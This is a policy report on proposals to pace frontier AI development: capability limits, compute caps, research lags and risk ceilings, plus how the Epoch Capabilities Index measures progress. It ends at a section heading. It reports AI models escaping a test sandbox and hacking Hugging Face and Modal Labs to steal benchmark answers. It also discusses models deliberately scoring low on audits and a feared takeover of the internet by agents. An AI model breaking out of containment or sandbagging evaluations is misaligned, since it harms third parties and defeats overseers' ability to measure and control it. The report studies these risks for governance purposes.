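# Capability limits for frontier AI: audited benchmark ceilings that rise over time

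## Capability limits and the proposals to pace AI development

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached. The best-known families are OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Developers and outside testers assess what these models can do through evaluations, which are structured tests of abilities or behaviour. Many evaluations use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks, such as mathematics problems or faults to repair in real software, with an agreed scoring method. A single benchmark covers only one kind of work, so researchers also combine results from many benchmarks into a capability index, which gives each model one overall score. The main example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI maintains.

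A capability limit is a rule that no covered model may score above a set level on an agreed measure, as tested by outside auditors. Suppose today's best models score 160 on some index and a law sets the limit at 165. A developer whose new model scores 163 may go on using it. A developer whose model scores 170 has broken the rule, even if it guards the model carefully and never sells it. A fixed limit would stay at 165 until someone decided to change it. A rising limit might go up by five points every year. Under an adaptive limit, the next level would depend on what researchers had learned about the danger in the meantime.

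As of December 2026, no government has adopted a capability limit. The closest example is from summer 2026, when the Trump administration held back particular models because of their capabilities. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. Officials worked with few rules and little transparency, whereas a capability limit would give developers a number to measure their models against in advance.

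### Capability triggers in company safety policies

Many developers already tie obligations to capability levels, though for a different purpose. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, compared the published safety policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine contained capability triggers, which are levels of ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. One of Anthropic's triggers was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI had two levels, "High", which required adequate safeguards before release, and "Critical", which also required them during development.

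Suppose a model reaches Anthropic's weapons trigger. The company tightens security to prevent theft of the model, blocks dangerous requests, and may then release it and start work on a more capable one. Under a capability limit, the company would have to wait, because safeguards don't change the model's score. Eight of the policies did include conditions for halting development, but only if safeguards fell short. Meta, for example, committed to stop if a model reached its critical threshold and the company could not mitigate the risk.

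The two kinds of rule also need different measurements. A trigger concerns one danger at a time, and most companies described theirs in words. Microsoft defended qualitative thresholds as more flexible while the science is still developing; xAI and Magic were unusual in relying on benchmark scores. A limit on general capability, by contrast, needs a single figure that rival companies will all accept.

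Existing public rules follow the trigger model. Under California's Senate Bill 53, large developers set their own thresholds for judging whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and must publish them. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must define their own measurable risk tiers, including at least one that their model has not yet reached.

### How pacing became a policy question in 2026

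On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test. By Nolan's account, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research system broke out of a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, through a previously unknown software flaw. They then reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark on which OpenAI was testing them. Hugging Face detected the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to the test. The models also hacked a second company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

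Several outside safety experts thought the episode might have crossed the Critical level in OpenAI's policy. Nolan wrote that the company had pledged to pause development at that level until it had better controls. OpenAI had not confirmed whether the episode crossed it. Outsiders have no good way to settle such a question when a company interprets its own trigger, which is a large part of the case for having auditors do the measuring.

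A week later, on July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signers wrote that their companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. Their only request was that the US government support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", and they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Pacing means controlling how soon developers build models above a given capability.

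The letter's website listed 1,171 names early on and later more than 1,300. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) reproduces a tally in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed. Senior people signed at a much higher rate, so the letter is better evidence of what leading researchers fear than of opinion across the workforce.

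The signers also agreed only loosely. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world must coordinate to slow down in order to survive. But Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, said that most of the signers he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate still much faster than today's (quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*). Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks the danger is far graver than the letter's wording implies, called that wording "softpedaling". The think tank IFP (the Institute for Progress) objected that the signers had given no specific justification for their claims, and that "pacing" could cover many different policies.

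Attempts to define the word precisely soon followed. In early August 2026, the forecasting group AI Futures Project set out four options in *How to pace the US frontier*. One was a cap, which could rise over time, on the capability of the models that companies use for AI research.

In September, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, went further than the letter. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which agents attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a group of agents with the same flaws and more ability could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked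 computers.

Amodei believed that even one or two more years before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to make models behave as intended. The case for any kind of limit relies on this judgement about how quickly safety research can move. Opponents of slowing down often ask what anyone would do with the extra time. Amodei thought this a fair objection in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive or to carry out attacks and safety researchers therefore had little to study. Today's models do show these failures, so researchers now have more to study.

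The essay's plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators access close to an employee's, which Anthropic committed to do immediately and unilaterally. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify compliance. Capability limits would be part of the second step, where Amodei warned that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. By November, the first bills on frontier AI were before Congress, but none had become law. By then, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) had added five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

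### Why speed itself became the worry

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems take over designing and training their successors. If each generation of models shortens the time needed to build the next, progress can accelerate without more people. Safety work may not accelerate with it. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) gives several examples. Defenders may still be fixing the weaknesses that one model exposed when a freely downloadable model of equal skill appears. A bill can take longer to pass than a company takes to produce a new generation of models, and a regulator who relies on quarterly reports may miss problems that arise between reports. Even a company's own evaluators could lose track if AI systems do most of the building.

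IFP described a similar danger. Anthropic's Mythos model brought a marked jump in hacking ability, and in the most worrying scenarios, jumps of that size would come every week or every day. Companies would have less time to adapt their monitoring, and the gap between a company's internal models and those the public can use would widen, concentrating power in the company.

The evidence that AI is taking over research work is fairly strong. IFP reported that the length of software tasks models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person, was doubling roughly every seven months. In one open-ended project on an AI safety problem, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. In a simple forecast, METR projects that AI will do more than 99% of AI research and development tasks by 2032, and leaders at OpenAI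 and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028.

IFP found it less clear whether this had already sped up overall progress. Anthropic's benchmarking showed a steeper trend beginning with the Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent figures showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. IFP also raised the possibility that full automation would only sustain the current trend, for instance because training data ran short. People who disagree about this could still accept the same rule, because a limit that rose with today's trend would barely constrain developers if progress stayed steady but would restrict them if it accelerated sharply. IFP suggested more generally that concrete thresholds might let people with different forecasts reach a compromise.

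### Input limits, safety gates and speed limits

Leicht, who writes on AI policy, sorted the ways to pace development into three types. Input limits, the first type, reduce the resources that go into making AI more capable, especially computing power. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposed that auditors verify how each company divides its computing power and that no more than 15% of it go to capabilities research. Leicht thought input limits were popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but also thought they were fairly easy to game.

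Safety gates require a developer to meet a safety standard before going further. A legally binding capability trigger would be a safety gate. Speed limits restrict how much progress a developer can make in a given period, regardless of its resources or safeguards.

Capability limits are a type of speed limit. They restrict how capable models can be but leave each company free to choose its methods and spending. The rising limit is the clearest example because it sets a speed of five index points a year. A fixed ceiling sets a speed of zero for any developer that has reached it, which amounts to a pause, and both Leicht and Amodei reject a pause. An adaptive limit also works partly like a safety gate, because the next increase depends on evidence. Leicht argued that lasting control over the pace would require combining the three types in sequence.

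Leicht also distinguished pacing from safety legislation. A person can oppose detailed safety rules and still want slower progress, so that society and its defenders have time to adapt without such rules, while someone else may want strict safety rules but no control over speed. Leicht expected politicians to try pacing soon, whether or not anyone had worked out how, and to use blunt measures, such as shutting down a company or banning new releases, if no better design was ready. IFP shared this concern and cited a recent proposal to ban AI data centres, which would slow research but also deprive every other use of AI of computing power.

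Anyone who wants a capability limit ready by then has to settle a series of questions, and most of the answers constrain the ones that follow:

1. Should the rule restrict computing power, the use of AI in research, the capability of models, or the estimated risk?
2. If it restricts capability, which measure should count?
3. At what level should the limit start, and how fast should it rise?
4. At what points must a developer have a model tested, and what must the developer do with one that scores too high?
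5. How much access, staff, time and independence do the auditors need?
6. How can auditors detect a misleading score, including one that a developer or a model has kept low on purpose?
7. Which legal powers would let a government enforce the result?
8. Would the limit slow development at all, and what would people give up for it?

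## Deciding what to limit: compute, research use, capability or risk

Developers make better models by combining computing power, or compute, with research, which both people and AI systems now do. A finished model's risk depends on its capabilities and the safeguards around it. A regulator could intervene at any of these points. Compute is the easiest to count but the least directly connected to harm. The regulator cares about risk, but no instrument measures it.

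| What the rule limits | What an inspector must observe | How directly it bears on danger | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for making models more capable | Every large computing job and its purpose | Indirectly, because better methods get more out of the same chips | Companies mislabel jobs or use chips that nobody has counted |
| Use of AI in AI research | Which models do research, and when the company trained them | Directly for runaway self-improvement, weakly for misuse by customers | Research continues with slightly older models |
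| Measured capability | Test scores of all models, including unreleased ones | Fairly directly, though scores ignore safeguards | Models score below their true ability, or tests miss the ability that matters |
| Estimated risk | Models, safeguards, security and plans together | It is the danger itself | Assessors guess, disagree or yield to pressure |

The August proposal from the AI Futures Project had four options: a temporary pause, minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research, a limit on the models that companies use for AI research, and a ceiling on estimated risk. The group would start with the simplest and move towards the more difficult, but would choose between the compute shares and the research limit. None of the options caps the capability of every model a company builds.

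### Limits on compute

The pause is the bluntest option. Companies would have to use 100% of their compute for inference for outside customers, meaning running finished models to answer customers' requests. A company might still stockpile training data, and its engineers could make models cheaper to run, but it could not train a new frontier model. The AI Futures Project regards the pause as a stopgap until the government has a rule that lets training resume.

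Minimum shares of compute leave some room for research. In the group's example, companies use at least 70% of their compute for customers and at least 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. An outside firm could create a loophole by using the models as a customer to generate training data, then selling that data to the company that made them. Companies would therefore have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data.

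Safety research is harder to police because much of it also makes models more capable, and the company knows far more about the work than a regulator does. The AI Futures Project would therefore require companies to publish it. A company that spent its safety share on capabilities research would pay for all the compute and then hand the results to its competitors. But researchers might avoid using the company's production code, which would make their findings less useful. So the group would begin with a share of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if all of it went to capabilities, and would let auditors approve exceptions to publication before the share rose to 25%. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models the separate choice of whether the extra safety compute should come from customers or from capabilities research.

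Under this option, the government would measure the capabilities of frontier models, perhaps with the ECI, and use the scores to adjust the minimum shares.

In November, Larsen and Dean worked out how auditors could check where compute goes. Their plan starts with Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures, which are regular public accounts of how a company has used its chips. The company logs who ran each job, on which chips and for how long. For research jobs, it also logs the code and data. It converts the hours to a common unit because some chips are much faster than others. AI systems and staff then sort the jobs by whether they could make models more capable. Work that advances both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities work. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with an estimated error rate and descriptions of, say, 30 randomly chosen projects from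 the non-capabilities group. An outside auditor verifies the account.

The slowdown itself starts only then, with a cap on compute for capabilities research. In one illustration, a company cuts that research from 64% of its compute to 19%. The share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%, and most of the rest goes to misuse monitoring and to research that doesn't advance capabilities. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

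Larsen and Dean don't think their basic procedure would work if companies had a strong reason to cheat. They worry most about companies using outside compute or misclassifying capabilities work, since both can happen without anyone plainly lying. They argue that stronger auditing could keep the error at around 6%. They also have no crisp definition of capabilities research, but for their purposes the exact line matters little as long as nobody can get large capability gains from permitted work.

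How much a compute cap slows progress depends on how far research can make up for having fewer chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) modelled the length of tasks that AI can complete and found that halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of task length. But this result depends on the assumption that algorithms improve only as fast as experimental compute allows. That assumption rules out a software-only explosion, in which AI systems improve their own methods ever faster on the same chips. The risk of such an explosion is one of the main reasons for wanting a limit.

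In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) attributed much, but not all, of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research to compute. METR had attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI. Tadepalli pointed out that a company with more productive researchers has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments, and that accounting for this brings AI's share below half. One formula used in the argument makes software progress proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this formula, if a company cut its research compute to a quarter and nothing else changed, progress would fall to about 54% of its former rate. Making up the loss would take roughly three times as much research labour. Better AI might supply that labour, although AI researchers also run on the capped compute.

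Another weakness of capping the share of compute is that total compute keeps growing. A company that went from 64% to 15% and then quadrupled its stock of chips would be doing nearly as much capabilities research as before. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggested an absolute figure instead, such as 10% of what companies were spending on compute at the end of 2026. According to the AI Futures Project, a constant share also causes most of its delay while models are still relatively weak, but extra time would be worth more later, when the danger is greater and more capable AI could help with safety research.

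### Limits on the use of AI in research

A rule could also restrict which models may help build the next ones, without limiting compute. In 2024, a group of international scientists proposed that no AI system should improve itself or other systems without explicit human approval and assistance. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) notes that nobody had settled what meaningful approval would involve. It defines a related milestone, the point at which AI automates most of a company's research and engineering. A company has reached it when giving up its AI agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. An auditor would have trouble establishing this, because no company is going to make those cuts to compare their effects.

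The AI Futures Project's third option relies on dates, which are easier to check. Companies could use a model for AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. The group also considered limiting research models to a maximum ECI score, which could rise over time. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), a post on the web forum LessWrong, calls the date rule a lag and a constant capability ceiling a freeze.

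A lag limits speed without any benchmark because it slows the loop through which AI improves AI. If a company finishes a model in January, a nine-month lag prevents the model from helping with research until October. Any successor it helps design must then wait another nine months, so each round of AI-assisted improvement takes at least nine months, however fast the company trains its models. A 90-day lag would allow about four rounds a year, and a 14-day lag up to 26. The lag doesn't limit how much AI improves in each round.

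The rule also holds a company back more when progress is faster, because a nine-month-old model is then further behind a new one. If progress is slow, the company loses little, so people who doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly might accept the rule, as they might accept a limit that rises with today's trend. The AI Futures Project saw two further advantages. Customers could be using a new model before the company's own researchers did, which would give the public time to react, and models would take longer to become capable of sabotaging AI research.

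Anthropic has begun a small trial in which it waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. The wait is meant to prevent the extreme case of recursive self-improvement with no human involvement. Amodei does not object to uses such as filtering data, which companies have done with AI for years. Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

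Critics thought both periods were too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculated that if six more generations of models separated us from disaster, 14-day waits would delay it by 84 days in total, and only if no progress built up during the waits. Progress would build up, because research continues with the previous model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, gave this as the reason the delay would be modest, since the previous model is only slightly behind the new one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supported waiting periods but also wanted them to be longer.

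It is hard to decide when a waiting period should start, because the end of training is hard to define. Developers save many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and may go on training after the model is already useful. If the wait starts at an early checkpoint, the version that researchers eventually use may be much stronger than the one that was held back. Starting at the final version would let the company decide when the wait begins. Another LessWrong post, annawang's *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026), would start the wait for each checkpoint when the developer files its hash, a short fingerprint that identifies the exact model, with an auditor. Until the wait was over, the developer could use that checkpoint only for safety testing. The minimum wait would be 10 days and might later rise to 90.

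This solves the dating problem but again requires measuring capability. Under annawang's rule, a family of models is covered once a checkpoint is "substantially more capable" than the last model to complete its wait. Amodei's version applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities". Someone has to decide what counts as substantial or significant. A lag avoids that judgement only if it covers every new model, however minor, as the nine-month rule would.

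Capability also builds up during the wait. annawang would let developers continue training, so by the time one checkpoint is cleared for use, a stronger and less tested one may already exist. If training had to stop too, developers would have a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and better algorithms would accumulate unused. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, called these unused algorithms a "software overhang", which could produce a burst of progress once training resumed or be stolen by spies in the meantime. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives two conditions for a limit on training compute to cause rapid progress later: somebody must suddenly lift or evade the limit, and progress must be able to catch up with where it would have been. A pause meets the first condition when it ends. A steady lag releases models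 one after another, so a jump is mainly a danger if the government repeals the rule or a company breaks it.

Auditors would still have to track compute under a lag. As Lifland pointed out, they would have to check that no restricted model was running on any of the company's chips, that models sold to customers were not doing research that was passed back to the company, and that the company was not renting a competitor's newer model. For the same reason, Lifland thought almost every form of pacing short of switching off the chips would need verified compute accounts.

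elifland and romeo judged compute caps to be about as good as lags, or slightly better, and said they might change their minds. Politics aside, they would combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately while a lag has more effect in the long run. If one turned out to be much easier to pass, they would push for that one.

### Limits on estimated risk

The AI Futures Project's fourth option, and its eventual favourite, would limit risk directly. Several independent assessors with employee-level access would each estimate the chance that a company's operations would cause an existential catastrophe over a given future period. The government would average their estimates and require every company to stay below a ceiling, for example 1% per month.

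The group reached that figure by assuming that full-speed development carried a 75% chance of AI takeover, and that regulation could reduce this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. It then divided the remaining risk among three companies. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for a year and a half, the combined chance of catastrophe would be about 42% (1 − 0.99^54). The group itself called the threshold enormously high and contrasted it with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

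A risk ceiling would reward precautions that the other limits would not. For example, a company that switched to algorithms that were ten times less efficient but much safer would gain room to continue development under a risk ceiling, but a compute cap would give it no reason to switch. If a company caught a model trying to shape its successor to serve the model's own ends, a risk ceiling would also give the company a reason to withdraw that model rather than merely slow down.

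All of this depends on the estimates being good. Westover argued that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Assessors would fall back on judgement, under heavy pressure to let development continue, and companies might carry on as before with official approval. Judgement also leaves room for favouritism, while a compute cap can apply to every company equally. A company told to stop only when the danger is near may also be unable to stop in time, a risk Westover compared to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake at the edge.

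Westover wanted to develop a science of risk assessment but didn't want to delay limits until it was ready. In the meantime, the government could cap research compute, impose a six-month lag, or ban the use of models made after January 2026 for AI research. Amodei would give safety judgements more weight now. Under the last of Amodei's five principles, a model that reached certain capability thresholds could not be trained or used unless safety and security had improved to match. Lifland seriously disagreed with this and preferred compute caps.

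### Limits on measured capability

The main argument for limiting capability itself is that the rule applies to the result, however a company achieved it. If researchers find an algorithm that gets twice as much from each chip, a company can train a more capable model under the same compute cap, but the gain will show up in the model's benchmark score. The same is true of gains from better data or new training methods.

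A narrower measure can miss large differences in overall capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compared two of OpenAI's older models, GPT-4o and o3. They had roughly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts unseen data after the first and largest stage of training, but GPT-4o scored 127 for overall capability and o3 scored 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces whatever succeeds.

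This matters because OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based on perplexity, another way of expressing that loss, together with other measurements. Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and ignores advances outside pretraining. Anthropic added that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and would use the time to find better training methods. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) supports the idea as one part of a larger system but says companies could game it. For example, a model that never used the letter Z would score poorly on perplexity but could still be extremely capable. A broad capability score would be harder to evade in these ways because it tests what the finished model can do.

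Capability is the hardest to measure of the quantities an inspector can observe. Inspectors can count chip-hours and check a model's date, but a score depends on which tests the auditors choose and how hard they try to bring out the model's best performance. Companies near the limit would want their models to score badly. The AI Futures Project thought auditors could probably detect this, for example by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks to see whether hidden ability emerged. Scores are also available only after a company has built the model. A company at the limit could keep improving its methods, which would increase the software overhang. Auditors would still need records of compute use to be sure they had seen every model.

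For these reasons, the AI Futures Project would use capability scores to adjust other limits. If a score were off by a few points, the government might set the compute shares slightly too high or too low and correct them after the next round of tests. Under a capability limit, the same error could decide whether a company could use a model that had taken months to build. But adjusting other limits means the government reacts only after capability has risen, and if AI-driven research is moving quickly, the next model may be finished before the new shares take effect.

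## Choosing how to measure capability

A score that decides whether a company may use a model has to meet three requirements. It must rank models reliably enough that two competent auditors would put the same model on the same side of the limit. It must still distinguish between models years later, when today's hardest tests have become easy. And it must rise with the abilities that make models dangerous, because a limit achieves little if models can get better at hacking or AI research without scoring higher.

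No existing measure does all of this well. The ECI is the most developed candidate, but it ranks models over long periods better than it tracks danger.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Researchers rarely run every model on the same benchmarks. They haven't run old models on the newest tests, and they seldom run new models on old ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) compares models despite these gaps by combining about 40 benchmarks and 200 models in one statistical framework. Epoch AI built the ECI on this work. Google DeepMind, whose models a capability limit would cover, funded the research and took part in it.

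The framework comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. It uses three kinds of number. Each model has a capability, C, which is its ECI score. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, on the same scale, and a slope, α, which determines how quickly scores rise as models become more capable. Epoch AI's *Methodology* links the three with a logistic formula, which produces an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1:

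expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability, close to 100% on a much easier benchmark, and close to 0% on a much harder one. The steeper a benchmark's slope, the narrower the range in between. For example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model needs about 35 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but about 13 on ARC-AGI.

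Take two invented models, A with a capability of 160 and B with 165, and three invented benchmarks. The formula gives these expected scores:

| Benchmark | Difficulty | Slope | Model A (160) | Model B (165) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 140 | 0.15 | 95% | 98% |
| Medium | 160 | 0.10 | 50% | 62% |
| Hard | 170 | 0.20 | 12% | 27% |

For Model B on the hard benchmark, α(C − D) is 0.20 × (165 − 170) = −1, and 1 / (1 + e^1) is about 27%.

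In practice, testers see only the scores and have to calculate capability from them. If p is the score, then C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / α. Model B's 62% on the medium benchmark gives 160 + 0.49 / 0.10, or about 165. Its 27% on the hard benchmark gives 170 − 0.99 / 0.20, also about 165. Real results don't agree this neatly, and nobody knows the difficulties and slopes in advance. Epoch AI therefore estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, looking for values that make the whole set of scores plausible. It reports the average estimate for each model and a 90% interval around it. The only data it uses are benchmark scores, so a model's release date, cost and developer don't directly affect its estimate.

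Easy tests are of little help in measuring models near a capability limit. If Model B scored 97% instead of 98% on the easy benchmark, that result alone would lower its estimated capability by almost three points. The same one-point drop on the hard benchmark would lower it by about a quarter of a point. Epoch AI's method assumes that scores near 0% and 100% vary less by chance, but this corrects only part of the problem.

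Epoch AI leaves out of its index any model that doesn't have at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%. This could be a problem for a capability limit, because a model far ahead of the existing tests, just the kind the limit was meant to stop, would have no index score until somebody built harder tests. The index has no maximum, so it can continue for as long as researchers keep adding harder benchmarks, but a regulator would have to make sure that they did.

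It would also have to decide what kind of benchmarks to commission. The LessWrong post *a benchmark is a sensor* describes a trade-off between precision and range. Questions of similar difficulty separate models sharply, but only within a narrow range of ability. Questions of mixed difficulty cover a wider range, but unless the test is very long, there are so few at each level that the results are noisy. Auditors could concentrate their questions around a fixed ceiling, but if the ceiling rose, those questions would become too easy to separate models near the new limit.

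### The trend and the margin of error

The numbers on the scale are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, and places every other model relative to those two.

In Epoch AI's data from September 1, 2026, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Among earlier models, it rose by 6 points a year. An older Epoch AI analysis, with data up to December 2025, found that the rate changed in April 2024, from about 8 points a year (90% interval 6 to 11) to about 15 (13 to 18). The dates and rates depend somewhat on the method, but both analyses found that the rate of progress roughly doubled.

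If the newer trend continued, the leading model in early December 2026 would score about 169, with a 90% range of 165 to 175. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place in late October, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 at 166.

Progress inside a company may be faster than these public figures suggest. METR has plotted Anthropic's models, including some that Anthropic had not released, on a variant of the index. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) reworks that graph and cites a trend of 29 points a year, about twice Epoch AI's rate. A government that raised a limit at the public rate could restrict one company far more than it intended. However, the index might give early warning of such an acceleration. In simulated data, Ho and colleagues could reliably detect a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months.

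A single model's score is much less certain than the trend. When Epoch AI analysed the data to December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had a 90% interval of 151.5 to 158.4. The width of that interval equals about half a year of progress at 14 points a year. If the limit had been 155, auditors could not have said with any confidence whether the model complied. By September 2026 the interval had narrowed to between 151.3 and 155.1, or about three months of progress, but a regulator could not have waited that long for a ruling. Claude Fable 5, then the top model in the data, had an interval of 159.3 to 165.8. The models that matter most to a limit tend to have some of the least certain scores, because they are new and few benchmarks are hard enough for them.

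The gap between two similar models is probably more certain than either model's score. Epoch AI treats the scores of its two reference models as exact, so the interval around any other score describes its distance from them. Models far above 150 share any error in the estimated distance between the reference models. If the true distance were 10% smaller than the estimate, a model at 162 would move up by about 1.3 points, but the gap between it and a model at 161 would grow by only about 0.1. Using the gap works best if both models have taken the same tests. Epoch AI's published intervals are for single models, so they don't show how much more certain the gaps are.

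A law could use this by defining the limit relative to a named model. For instance, it might forbid any model that scores more than five points above GPT-5.6 Sol and require auditors to run both models on the same benchmarks. This would also help because scores change after publication. Epoch AI explains that new results can shift the scores of models whose own results have stayed the same, because it estimates model scores and benchmark difficulties together. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Claude Fable 5.1 had 164 points when GPT-6 Astra first appeared on the index. By late October it had 166. Under a limit of 165, Anthropic would have gone from complying with the law to violating it with the same model. Regulators could prevent this by freezing the benchmarks and their estimated difficulties for each round of decisions.

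The broad order of models is more stable. When Epoch AI added older and sparser data to analyze the trend, all but two models moved by at most one place, and Claude 3 Haiku moved the most, falling from 97th to 102nd. The order is less settled at the top, where a limit would apply. Artificial Analysis (2026), which publishes a rival index, ranked Fable 5.1 ahead of GPT-6 Astra on September 4, 2026, and reported a tie five days later.

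### Whether index points are equal steps

A limit that rises by five points a year permits the same amount of progress each year only if five points represent the same increase in ability at 165 as at 200, and benchmark scores can't establish that they do.

The distances between models on the index depend on the logistic curve, a standard formula from educational testing that Epoch AI chose to fit the scores. Other S-shaped curves might fit about as well, and they would keep the models in nearly the same order but change the distances between them. IQ has the same problem. The steps from 100 to 115 and from 130 to 145 are both 15 points, but nobody can show that they represent the same increase in intelligence.

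The benchmarks also affect the spacing. Researchers tend to write tests that current models can only partly solve, since they learn little from other tests. Many benchmarks from 2024 onwards cover mathematics, programming and multi-step problems, which are the strengths of reasoning models. Some of the apparent doubling in the speed of progress could therefore come from a change in the tests.

Epoch AI replies that the scale is linear in theory, so a jump from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but that other things people care about may not rise in proportion. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time.

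How large an advance looks depends heavily on the scale used to measure it. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. Measured in minutes, that update was a bigger advance than all earlier AI progress combined. On the ECI, it was an advance of five points, from 150 to 155, or about four months of progress at the usual rate.

The objection matters little for a fixed ceiling, because auditors only need to know whether a model is above or below it. It is more serious for a rising limit. Epoch AI's reply defends the index as a measure of general ability but doesn't establish how danger rises with it, so a five-point increase could be harmless at one level and make a new kind of attack possible at another. Lawmakers should treat the yearly increase as a policy choice that they will have to review, since each step may not add the same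 risk.

### Time horizon

METR's time horizon has the advantage of using ordinary units of time. A ban on models that can do a month of an engineer's work is easier to explain to a legislature than a ban on models that score above 165. To calculate the time horizon, METR times skilled people on tasks, most of them in software, then gives a model the same tasks. It fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures, with task length on a logarithmic scale, and finds the length at which the model succeeds half the time.

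Time-horizon estimates are imprecise, however. In METR results collected by Epoch AI, OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of 91 minutes, with a range of 46 to 163. The top of that range is about three and a half times the bottom, which would be roughly nine points on the ECI at five points per doubling. o3's interval on the ECI is only about three points wide.

The result also depends on whom METR times. METR found that its own engineers were about ten times faster than outside testers at tasks from its codebase. A task that takes an outside tester eight hours could take a METR engineer less than an hour, so a law would have to define the reference worker as well as the number of hours. The method also becomes expensive as models improve. To calibrate a month-long task, METR would have to pay several people for a month's work each, and it would need many such tasks.

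### Pretraining loss

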